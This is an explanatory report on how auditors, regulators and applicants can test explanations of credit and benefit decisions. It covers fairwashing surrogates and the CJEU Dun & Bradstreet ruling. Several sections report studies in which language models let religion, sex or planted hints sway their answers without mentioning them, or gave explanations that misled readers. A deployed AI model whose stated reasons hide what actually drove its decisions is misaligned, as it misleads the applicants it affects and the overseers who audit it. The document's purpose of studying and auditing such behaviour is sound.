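A reader who trusted the 95% figure would conclude that the lender approves immigrants as often as others, when it approves them half as often. Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that closely match an unfair model but look much fairer. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) reports that such lists can also closely match the model's decisions about people whose data was not used to build them. Repeating the test on new applicants may therefore not reveal that the rules are misleading.

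High fidelity can also be nearly meaningless even when nobody is being deceptive. If a lender approves 95% of applicants, the single rule "approve everyone" has a fidelity of 95% but explains none of the refusals. The consumer group should therefore calculate fidelity separately for approved and refused applicants, as well as for each group of people.

### Comparing errors between groups

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turned the comparison between groups into a test for misleading surrogates. Applicants supply their details and the decisions they received, and the auditor runs the company's surrogate on the same cases. For each group, the auditor calculates how often the surrogate approves people the model approved, and how often it approves people the model refused. The test combines the differences between the groups' rates into one number, which is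 zero when the rates are identical. If the number exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as misleading. The gap between 66.7% and 2.8% in the table would raise this number.

The threshold can't be zero, because even an honest surrogate tends to make an unfair model look fairer. If the surrogate's error rates are the same in both groups, then:

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (T − F)

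The gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates, T is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and F is the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and the surrogate has a T of 90% and an F of 10% for both groups. The surrogate's gap is then 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 points, so it understates the model's unfairness by 4 points through ordinary imprecision.

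In experiments on income, bank marketing and criminal records, Shamsabadi and colleagues found much larger differences between groups in deliberately misleading surrogates than in honest ones. They also considered a company that knew about the test and tried to pass it. One model of the criminal records had a gap of 21.4 points, but with a threshold of 0.2, the company could pass with a surrogate that showed no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest-looking surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points. A low threshold therefore limits how much a company can hide, but it also raises the risk of accusing an honest company. A high result does not prove intent either, because a surrogate may fit a small group badly for lack of data.

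### Contradictory pairs

A single applicant can't calculate fidelity. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare her to a clubgoer whom a bouncer turns away, supposedly for wearing white shoes. The clubgoer can confirm that her shoes are white and that she was turned away, but not that the bouncer turns away everyone in white shoes. A genuine rule against white shoes would have had the same effect on her. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can refute such a reason from one case, because some acceptable rule always fits a single decision.

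If another person then walks in wearing white shoes, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. These two people are a contradictory pair, meaning that they are alike on every stated factor but the bouncer treated them differently. Among all the possible cases, such a pair exists if and only if the decisions depend on something besides the stated factors, though finding one may take a long search.

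A contradictory pair proves that the stated factors are incomplete, but it doesn't identify the missing factor or show that using it was wrong. The thresholds may have changed between the two decisions, or a loan officer may have overridden the model for one of two identical applicants. The consumer group should compare decisions from the same period and ask the lender about overrides before it alleges discrimination.

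If a share p of pairs are contradictory, the chance of finding at least one among n random pairs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the chance of finding at least one contradiction is 63% for 1,000 pairs and 95% for 3,000. If the group checks 3,000 pairs and finds no contradiction, it can be fairly confident that p is below 0.001. It can't rule out p = 0.0001, because at that rate 3,000 pairs would include a contradiction only 26% of the time. The formula assumes independent pairs, so reusing a few people in many pairs gives less assurance.

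Le Merrer and Trédan estimated p for neural networks that they had trained on German credit records. They took real customers and replaced four sensitive items (employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status) with those of other customers. The networks changed their decision in 4.25% of cases. When only sex and marital status changed, the figure was 0.27%. By the formula, a 99% chance of finding a contradiction takes about 106 pairs in the first case and 1,700 in the second. (Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.)

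They could create as many matching pairs as they wanted, but the consumer group has to find such pairs in its records. If the published rules use ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With 10,000 applicants spread evenly among them, about 49,000 pairs match on every factor. With twenty factors, there are more than a million combinations and only about 48 matching pairs. A lender that publishes a longer and apparently more informative list is therefore harder to contradict.

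Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study explanations that apply to cases similar to the one being explained. They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people each explanation covers. If a reason applies to 1% of applicants, 10,000 records should include about 100 of them, but if it applies to one in a million, the records will probably include nobody to compare. In one of their constructed examples with d features, an explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases it covers or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases. With twenty features, that share is less than one in a billion.

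They conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't verify explanations of complex data such as images, though they may still be able to check rules for tables with few columns. Their framework leaves out Shapley values, which don't specify which similar cases they apply to. They treat passing the check as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

A company can pass a check by choosing which true explanation to give. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied statements about what would have changed a decision. In their demonstration on census records, a fictitious provider claims to report the explanation that requires changing the fewest facts about a person, but secretly avoids any that mention sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who could rerun the provider's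 stated procedure would have found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and 8 in the first 100. At that rate, an auditor checking ten random cases would find none 43% of the time. Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible in practice for an auditor without access to the procedure. Looking for contradictory pairs doesn't help here, because every explanation the provider gives is true.

### When the company supplies the decisions

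The consumer group got its decisions from applicants. Many auditors instead send test cases to an interface that the company runs, and the company can answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a related kind of manipulation with 1,500 small models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Some reported answers were genuine, and others belonged to a similar case with the opposite outcome. Programs that saw only the case and a yes-or-no answer were no better than chance at telling genuine answers from false ones, however much data or computing power they had. They improved only when they also received the model's score or its internal values.

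In a separate experiment, yes-or-no answers were often sufficient to estimate the difference between two groups' average predictions, and more queries made the estimates more accurate. An auditor can therefore estimate such a gap from yes-or-no answers alone, provided the answers are genuine.

Checking whether they are genuine takes a source that the company does not control, such as decisions collected from its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, show how to use one that doesn't match the company's data perfectly. In their experiment, the auditor has to guess each person's sex from their name and is right 94.2% of the time. Even an honest company would then produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons. If it had altered 10% of its answers, the expected number would be about 19:

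127 × (0.10 × 0.942 + 0.90 × 0.058) ≈ 19

The auditor had a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries. The auditor must estimate the 94.2% figure independently, because a company that supplied it could understate it and present altered answers as matching errors.

An auditor may also have cases with known right answers. A company that alters its answers to look fair usually makes some of them wrong, so an unusually high error rate is suspicious. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this test fails if the company knows what the auditor will compare its answers with. Even when the reference cases were secret, some unfairness stayed hidden in three of four experimental settings with up to 5,000 cases. The exception was a model that judged whether people in photographs were smiling. Models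 make few mistakes on that task, so altered answers stand out. Loan defaults are much harder to predict, so a dishonest lender could probably hide more unfairness.

If an auditor investigates only the factors that a company reports as important, the company can keep a factor from being investigated by leaving it out of the report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) recommends reserving a small share of checks for factors chosen without regard to the report, which removes the incentive to omit factors without increasing the total number of checks. Results from five language models on four benchmarks supported the idea, although the models responded reliably only when the researchers spelled out the incentives. A consumer group with time for 100 checks could use ten of them on items that the lender's rules never mention.

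### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Much of this work is necessary because the published rules and the model are different things. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should make important decisions with models that people can read. She reasoned that a surrogate that always matched the model could replace it, so any surrogate that can't replace it must sometimes be wrong. A surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reader can't tell which cases those are.

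Surrogates can also make a model look worse than it is. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS, a commercial score that Florida courts used to assess defendants, and concluded that the score depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objected that COMPAS appeared to use age in a way the formula couldn't represent, so the formula may have attributed an effect of age to race. Neither side could check, because the company kept the workings of COMPAS secret, so the score may still have depended on race.

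Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful items, such as income or past offences, rather than pixels. On the Florida records, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would let organisations use a black box but require them to report how accurate an interpretable model would be.

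In Wang and Lin's experiments with hybrid systems, the accuracy lost by handing cases to rules depended heavily on the dataset. The experiments used short lists of rules, and a scorecard or a larger decision tree might have done better. This uncertainty makes the milder proposal attractive, because each lender would have to make the comparison on its own data.

Companies also have commercial reasons to resist. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect strong opposition to any requirement to publish models that are valuable intellectual property, and a readable model is especially easy to copy. Rudin's proposal doesn't require publication, since a lender could show a readable model only to its regulator. But the consumer group would still have to work from cases and outcomes.

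The method of Guidotti and colleagues works on any system that can still process test cases, including mixtures of old software and hand-written rules. An expert with access to a black box could therefore use the method to examine a refusal made last year, which a better future model would not explain. This is a good reason to keep developing surrogates, but it doesn't justify building more systems that need them.

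Readable models need checking too. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, and Massachusetts still alleged that some of its denial letters gave the wrong reasons. A lender could also publish one model and use another. However, outside checks are more effective when the lender has committed to a simple model. Hinns and colleagues point out that limiting a model's complexity makes some combinations of reported explanations impossible, so an auditor who finds such a combination knows that something is missing. A lender that publishes a surrogate can dismiss 500 mismatches in 10,000 decisions as normal approximation error, but one that claims its published rules are the model has to explain even a single mismatch. The cause might be a data error, a change in the rules or an employee's override.

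## Checking whether a stated reason predicts or changes the outcome

A consumer group needs thousands of decisions to test a lender's published rules, but someone who can rerun a decision can learn a lot about a single explanation by altering a few cases. Suppose a lender uses a language model to review loan applications, and the model rejects a man's application with the explanation that his debts are too high for his income. The lender can lower the debts in his file and see whether the model approves him. It can ask an employee to predict the model's decisions on similar applications, with and without the explanation. It can also check whether the man would get a loan if he acted on the explanation by paying off some of his debts. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

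### Changing cited and uncited factors

If the man's debts explain the refusal, lowering them should change the decision, and changing a factor the explanation omits should not. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for omitted factors by testing seven language models as loan officers. Two of the applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. In its reasoning, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when refusing, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

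One such pair proves little, because trivial edits can also change a language model's answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives the example of removing a comma. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore repeated each change on up to 2,500 applications and compared the effects in both directions. In an invented example, adding a sentence to 1,000 applications turns 60 refusals into approvals and 23 approvals into refusals. Random changes tend to cancel out, so the net gain of 37 approvals, or 3.7 percentage points, is evidence that the sentence matters. Arcuschin and colleagues found a 3.7-point advantage for applicants from minority religions with Claude Sonnet 4.

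They classed a factor as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. For religion, the share was 12.4%. Their results for loans were as follows:

| Unmentioned factor that raised approvals | Models affected | Increase in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficiency in English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
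| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

A model can be missing from a row because its reasoning cited the factor more often, so its absence does not show that the factor had no effect on its decisions. The researchers counted even a dismissal as a mention. For instance, the reasoning of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If those details did affect the decision, that statement would be more misleading than not mentioning them.

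The test also depends on each edit changing only one factor. A language model wrote the edits, and the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors because the edits changed too much else. To check the method, they instructed a model to favour or penalise certain factors without mentioning them. The method found 85% of these hidden biases.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the US bank BNY examined the factors that models do cite. They asked eight models to match fictional clients with financial advisers. Each client's profile contained 18 facts, and each model chose one of 13 advisers and named three facts as the strongest influences on its choice. The researchers then changed each fact to a very different value and recorded how often the choice changed. In 57.6% of cases, changing at least one fact that the model had not named altered the choice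 more often than changing the weakest of the three it had named.

That comparison is a strict test of the models, because it sets the most influential of 15 uncited facts against the least influential of three cited ones, and each score comes from only three runs. Changing a cited fact changed the choice 58.4% of the time on average, and changing one of the three most influential uncited facts did so 56.1% of the time. The cited facts were therefore influential, but not necessarily the three most influential. When the models rated the risk of prompts, as a policy-reading classifier might, the 57.6% figure fell to 25.8%, partly because each prompt contained at most four risky elements, which left few uncited ones to compare.

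Pawar and colleagues also kept one fact and replaced the other 17 with "unknown", to test whether that fact alone reproduced the choice. By this measure, GPT-5.4 omitted a stronger fact in 76% of its explanations when it did not reason first, and in 40% when it reasoned at high effort. More reasoning did not consistently improve how it ranked the facts it named.

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) require an explanation to mention a factor if and only if it changed the decision. Without the "only if", an explanation could avoid omissions by listing everything. In their example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and concludes that Jordan wanted to help. When the word "secretly" is added, the explanation should mention the secrecy if the model now concludes that Jordan wanted to take credit,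 and leave it out if the conclusion stays the same.

Suppose researchers insert 100 words in this way, each into a different question:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 30 | 10 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 50 |

The explanations mention 75% of the words that mattered, but a model that repeated every inserted word would score 100% on that measure. Cheah and colleagues instead use the correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it:

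(30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 0.58

A model that always mentioned the word, or never did, would score zero. The researchers trained two small models, rewarding them when they mentioned a word that had influenced their answer or left out one that had not. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on questions not used in training. The improvement carried over much less well to a different kind of insertion.

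### Planted hints

Researchers rarely know in advance which factors influence a model, so many add one deliberately. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

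Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. The model answers a question without a hint and chooses, say, B.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes to D, the hint counts as influential. If the model stays with B or moves to C, Young leaves the case out.
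4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint. It was 35.5% when the hint was that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and 79.4% when the answer supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

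Percentages from different experiments are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues', possibly because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, or because the model had changed. Even on the same responses, a second judging method raised Young's overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The reader may also never see the part of the output that mentions the hint. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A company that shows customers only the final answer would hide nearly all of such a model's disclosures.

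Newer models also follow hints. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them followed simple hints, often without mentioning them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They asked three small models to answer the same question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of several explanations would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, this chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B after 16 attempts but stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in a hidden data field or a visual mark.

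They also replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer then changed in many cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the hint, which is good evidence that the reasoning can contribute to the answer even when it omits the hint. This is less reassuring for someone who receives only one explanation. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it, but 87% of readers would still get an explanation that didn't.

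### Predicting the answers to altered cases

Tests with planted hints can reveal specific omissions in an explanation, but not whether it is useful overall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether explanations help a reader predict what a model will do next. For example, if a model concludes that a patient has heart disease and mentions his age, a reader who knows this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a similar but younger patient.

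The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered subjects such as diabetes, income and employees who leave their jobs. In most of the datasets, the second case in each pair was a real record that differed from the first in one or two facts. Five other language models acted as readers. Each saw the first case, the tested model's answer and the second case, and predicted the answer to the second case. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The researchers then calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

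gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the readers were right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate.

Explanations from all 18 models improved accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. The average gain by subject ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents to 42.8% for diabetes.

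Explanations might help only because they remind the reader of sensible reasons for the answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. However, the replacements produced most of the gain, so a good result on this test does not establish that an explanation reports how the model reached its answer.

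Some explanations were highly misleading, which the researchers define as leading all five readers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and in about 7% for frontier models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight again.

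Leaving out a factor that affects few cases has little effect on the gain. Religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 points, so a reader who knew only how the model treated debts and income could predict most of its loan decisions without suspecting that religion mattered. The test also used language models as readers, and people might benefit more or less from the same explanations.

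### Acting on the reason

A person who is refused a benefit or a loan may care more about what to change than about predicting other decisions. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested whether explanations help people know what to change, using systems that decide entirely by written rules. In these systems, a program can calculate every true reason for a denial, and a language model only writes the explanation.

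One example is an application for US public housing from a family that has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Under the rules, either fact is enough to bar admission. Given the rules and the application, Gemma 4 12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but the family would gain nothing by acting on it:

| Family's assets | Owns a suitable home | Decision |
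|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | Yes | Denied |
| Within the limit | Yes | Denied |
| Above the limit | No | Denied |
| Within the limit | No | Admitted |

Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the factors it cites would reverse the decision. The change must not alter what the person is asking for, because a student who wants one grant gains little from learning that she could apply for another.

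A ground for denial is a set of facts that guarantees denial, but no longer does if any fact is removed. An explanation is recourse-valid if and only if it cites at least one changeable factor from every ground. If it misses a ground, the person can change everything it cites and still be denied, because the facts in that ground remain. If it cites a factor from each, the uncited facts don't guarantee denial on their own, so some change to the cited ones will reverse the denial. Citing one ground is therefore enough only if that ground shares a factor with every other. The assets and home ownership grounds share no factor, so the family needs to hear about both.

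Two grounds for refusal can share a factor. Suppose a lender refuses people with card balances above $8,000 if they also earn less than $30,000 or have been in their job for less than a year. A woman owes $9,000, earns $28,000 and started her job six months ago. Her balances and income are one ground for refusal, and her balances and time in the job are another. A letter that mentions only her balances and income is recourse-valid, because paying off $1,000 removes both grounds. But if she responds by finding a better-paid job, the lender will refuse her again on the second ground.

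Arunkumar V adapted seven rule systems: two for access to documents and code, two for admitting software to a computing cluster, and the US eligibility rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing. In six of them, at least 95% of the denials with several grounds could not be reversed by correcting just one. The exception was a code-access policy whose grounds shared a factor. These percentages count every possible combination of facts equally, so they do not measure how often real applicants face several grounds.

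Twenty language models then wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model extracted the factors each explanation cited, and a program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision, which would make the explanation recourse-valid. The measure of whether correct explanations are also useful is the chance that a randomly chosen recourse-valid explanation scores higher for correctness than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that correctness predicts validity no better than chance.

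For the eleven smallest models, the value was 0.93 when a denial had only one ground and 0.49 when it had several. Correctly naming a single ground tells the person what has to change, but when there are several independent grounds, an explanation can be correct by naming any one of them, so its correctness doesn't show whether it names enough of them to reverse the denial. Across all 20 models, when a denial had several grounds, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete ground left the person with no way to reverse the denial.

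Asking a language model whether the explanations are correct has the same weakness. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations as correct, but their ratings separated valid from invalid explanations only slightly better than chance (0.56 to 0.62). When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, but the weakest judge scored 0.67. A company would need to check its judge against exact results before relying on it.

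More capable models gave better explanations. When a denial had several grounds, 92% to 99% of the frontier models' explanations were recourse-valid, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. With four or more grounds, the frontier models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised Gemma 3 12B's rate by 61 percentage points, but it also made the small models' explanations longer and usually led them to cite more irrelevant facts.

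These rates are optimistic because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if some change to the factors it cites would work, even a change it never suggests. Arunkumar V also asked 13 models to write directly to the person, then tried their advice exactly as written. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, while 37% to 95% of the same models' explanations were recourse-valid.

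Arunkumar V examined benefit denials with several grounds, holding fixed the facts that applicants cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. Depending on the programme, between 45% and 86% of these denials had no route to approval. Explanations for these applicants should state that nothing they can do would change the result. The study did not measure whether the models' explanations did this.

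### Credit reasons that cannot change the decision

Lenders' letters can have the same problem. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, examined lists of the four factors with the highest SHAP scores, the kind of list from which many lenders choose their reasons. For each factor, they calculated a responsiveness score:

responsiveness = possible changes to the factor that bring approval / all possible changes to it

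In one of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always work and scores 1. Her age scores 0, because she cannot choose to change it.

They applied the score to three public datasets, using a simple statistical model for each. The first three columns of figures divide the refused applicants by what they could do:

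| Dataset | Could pass by changing one factor | Only by changing several | Could not pass | SHAP lists with no factor that works alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| German loans | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100% |
| US consumer credit | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% |

Almost three-quarters of the refused applicants in the German data could have passed by changing one factor, but none of their lists included such a factor. One cause is that only 9 of the 36 fields in those records could change. When Cheon and colleagues removed the unchangeable fields before ranking the rest, 65.1% of the lists still contained no factor that would have been enough on its own for the applicant to pass.

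The last column is a strict test because it counts only factors that would help on their own. In the home-equity data, no single factor would have helped 59% of refused applicants. SHAP lists gave a useful factor to only 22.7% of all refused applicants, just over half of the 41% who had one.

Naming the right factor may not be enough either. With a more complex model, one applicant using 99% of her available credit would have been approved if she had reduced this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another could have gained approval through a change in income, but only by earning at least $581 less a month. Reason codes such as "balances too high" do not specify how far a figure must move, and few people would guess that they needed a lower income.

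Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by responsiveness instead of SHAP score. This would give applicants better advice, but it could conflict with the duty to state the principal reasons for a refusal. For example, adding a guarantor might bring approval even if the lender refused someone mainly because of missed payments. Their method also gives no reasons to applicants who could not get approved by changing one factor, but US law entitles everyone refused credit to a statement of reasons. Lenders could avoid both problems by still stating the principal reasons and explaining in a separate section what would change the decision, or that nothing would.

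### Choosing a test

An auditor who suspects discrimination should change the factors that an explanation leaves out. An employee who has to anticipate a model's decisions needs explanations that improve predictions, and a refused applicant needs to know whether acting on the reasons would work. The answers can differ even for very simple rules:

| Explanation | Changing one cited factor reverses the decision | Helps predict altered cases | Acting on it works |
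|---|---|---|---|
| "You are under 18", to a seventeen-year-old who otherwise qualifies for a loan | Yes | Yes | No, he can only wait |
| "Your assets exceed the limit", to the family that also owns a home | No | Sometimes | No |
| "Your assets exceed the limit and you own a suitable home", to the same family | No | Yes | Yes |

The explanation that mentions only assets correctly predicts that the family would still be ineligible without the home, but wrongly suggests that the family would qualify with fewer assets. The fuller explanation is the best the family could get, but it fails a test that changes one factor at a time, because either factor alone is enough to bar admission. Testers should therefore also change the cited factors together.

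An explanation can pass every test in the table and still omit a factor that affected the decision. Suppose the stated reason for refusing a man credit is his debts. Lowering the debts may bring approval, and knowing about applicants' debts may help a reader predict most other decisions. A sentence about his religion could still have made the difference in his case, and only a test that changes the religion given in his application would reveal it. He cannot run that test without submitting a false application, so the lender has to run it, or an auditor who can rerun the lender's system.

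## Verifying explanations with access to the system

A court, regulator or auditor with access to a lender's system can check the reason given in a single letter without collecting thousands of other decisions, if the lender kept the right records.

### Replaying one decision

Suppose another man applies to the lender with the three eligibility rules and the 9% threshold. The lender refuses him and gives one reason, "income insufficient". A year later he complains to a regulator, and an examiner asks the lender for seven records:

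| Record | Entry for this applicant | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income $31,000, oldest account 14 months, and about 38 other items | His finances have changed since |
| Model version | Version 4 | The lender now uses version 5 |
| Score | 10.4% | To confirm that the rerun matches the original |
| Threshold | 9% | The lender may have moved it |
| Rules evaluated | Adult, no open bankruptcy and income of at least $24,000 (all passed); risk below 9% (failed) | To see which rules he passed |
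| Rule that fired | "Deny if the estimated risk is 9% or more" | To find the stage that refused him |
| Reason sent | "Income insufficient" | This is the claim she is testing |

She then replays the decision:

1. She runs version 4 on the saved inputs and gets 10.4%, which matches the record. A different number would mean that the inputs, the model or the record was wrong, and she would have to resolve that first.
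2. She applies the rules that were in force on the day. The man passes the income rule and fails only the risk rule, so the reason has to come from the model.
3. She calculates Shapley values against the lender's reference, an approved applicant with an 8% risk. The gap in log odds is 0.29. The length of his credit history contributes 0.24, recent credit inquiries contribute 0.08 and income contributes −0.03, so his income slightly helped him.
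4. She changes the inputs one at a time. With an income of $60,000 his risk is still 10.1%, and the lender would refuse him. With an oldest account of six years it is 7.9%, and the lender would approve him.

She needed only one case to show that the stated reason is false. If she had used version 5, and that version penalised incomes below $40,000, the replay might have wrongly confirmed the letter's reason.

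The examiner also needs the lender's reference for the third step. The list of reasons in use at the time would show whether the lender had a phrase for a short credit history, and a record of any employee override would show whether the model's result was final. The Earnest settlement requires many of these records.

Replaying a language model's decision is harder, because the same input can produce different answers. The lender would have to save the full text it sent to the model and the settings it used. The examiner would then have to rerun the case many times and report how often each outcome occurred. If an outside company supplies the model and has retired the version the lender used, nobody can replay the decision.

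An examiner can also estimate what share of letters are wrong. If she picks 400 refusals at random and finds a false reason in 12, the rate is about 3%, with a margin of error of roughly 1.7 percentage points. She has to choose the cases herself, since a lender could pick ones where it knows the letter is accurate. With records for every applicant, she could also run the removal test on the whole system.

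A replay relies on the saved records being genuine. The applicant's own copies of his application and letter provide some protection, but he has no copy of the score.

### The ten-euro phone contract

According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing.

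The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, arguing that it did not have to tell her more because of a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand her score.

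The ruling became final, but CK still got no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
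- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone aged 25 to 34 gets the same number

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check this information, so the agency would have to add a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

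A fictitious example shows why other people's scores are useful. Suppose an agency scores customers on three factors, with a pass mark of 50, and tells customer A that all three count equally. In fact, address counts for 80% of the score and the other two factors for 10% each.

| | Values for age, sex and address | Score with equal weights | Score with the real weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 80, 90, 20 | 63 | 33 |
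| Customer B | 20, 30, 85 | 45 | 73 |

If the agency tells customer A that her score is 63, her arithmetic will confirm it, but she cannot work out the real weights from her own file. If she also learns customer B's factor values and score of 73, she can tell that the agency did not weight the factors equally. But this information is B's personal data. The Vienna court therefore asked whether an agency could disguise the other people's identities, or show their data only to an authority or a court.

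### What the Court of Justice required

On February 27, 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people in CK's position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The purpose is to let them contest the decision. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

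The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, and the other conditions mean an ordinary reader must be able to follow it. The Court added that the Vienna court could decide it was enough for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That would be useful to her, but it lets a company choose which of several true answers to give.

The Court also said that if the agency had never given CK the profile it produced for the phone company, she could obtain it under her general right of access to her data. The agency would also have to explain how it had arrived at that profile and why it differed from the result it had reported to her.

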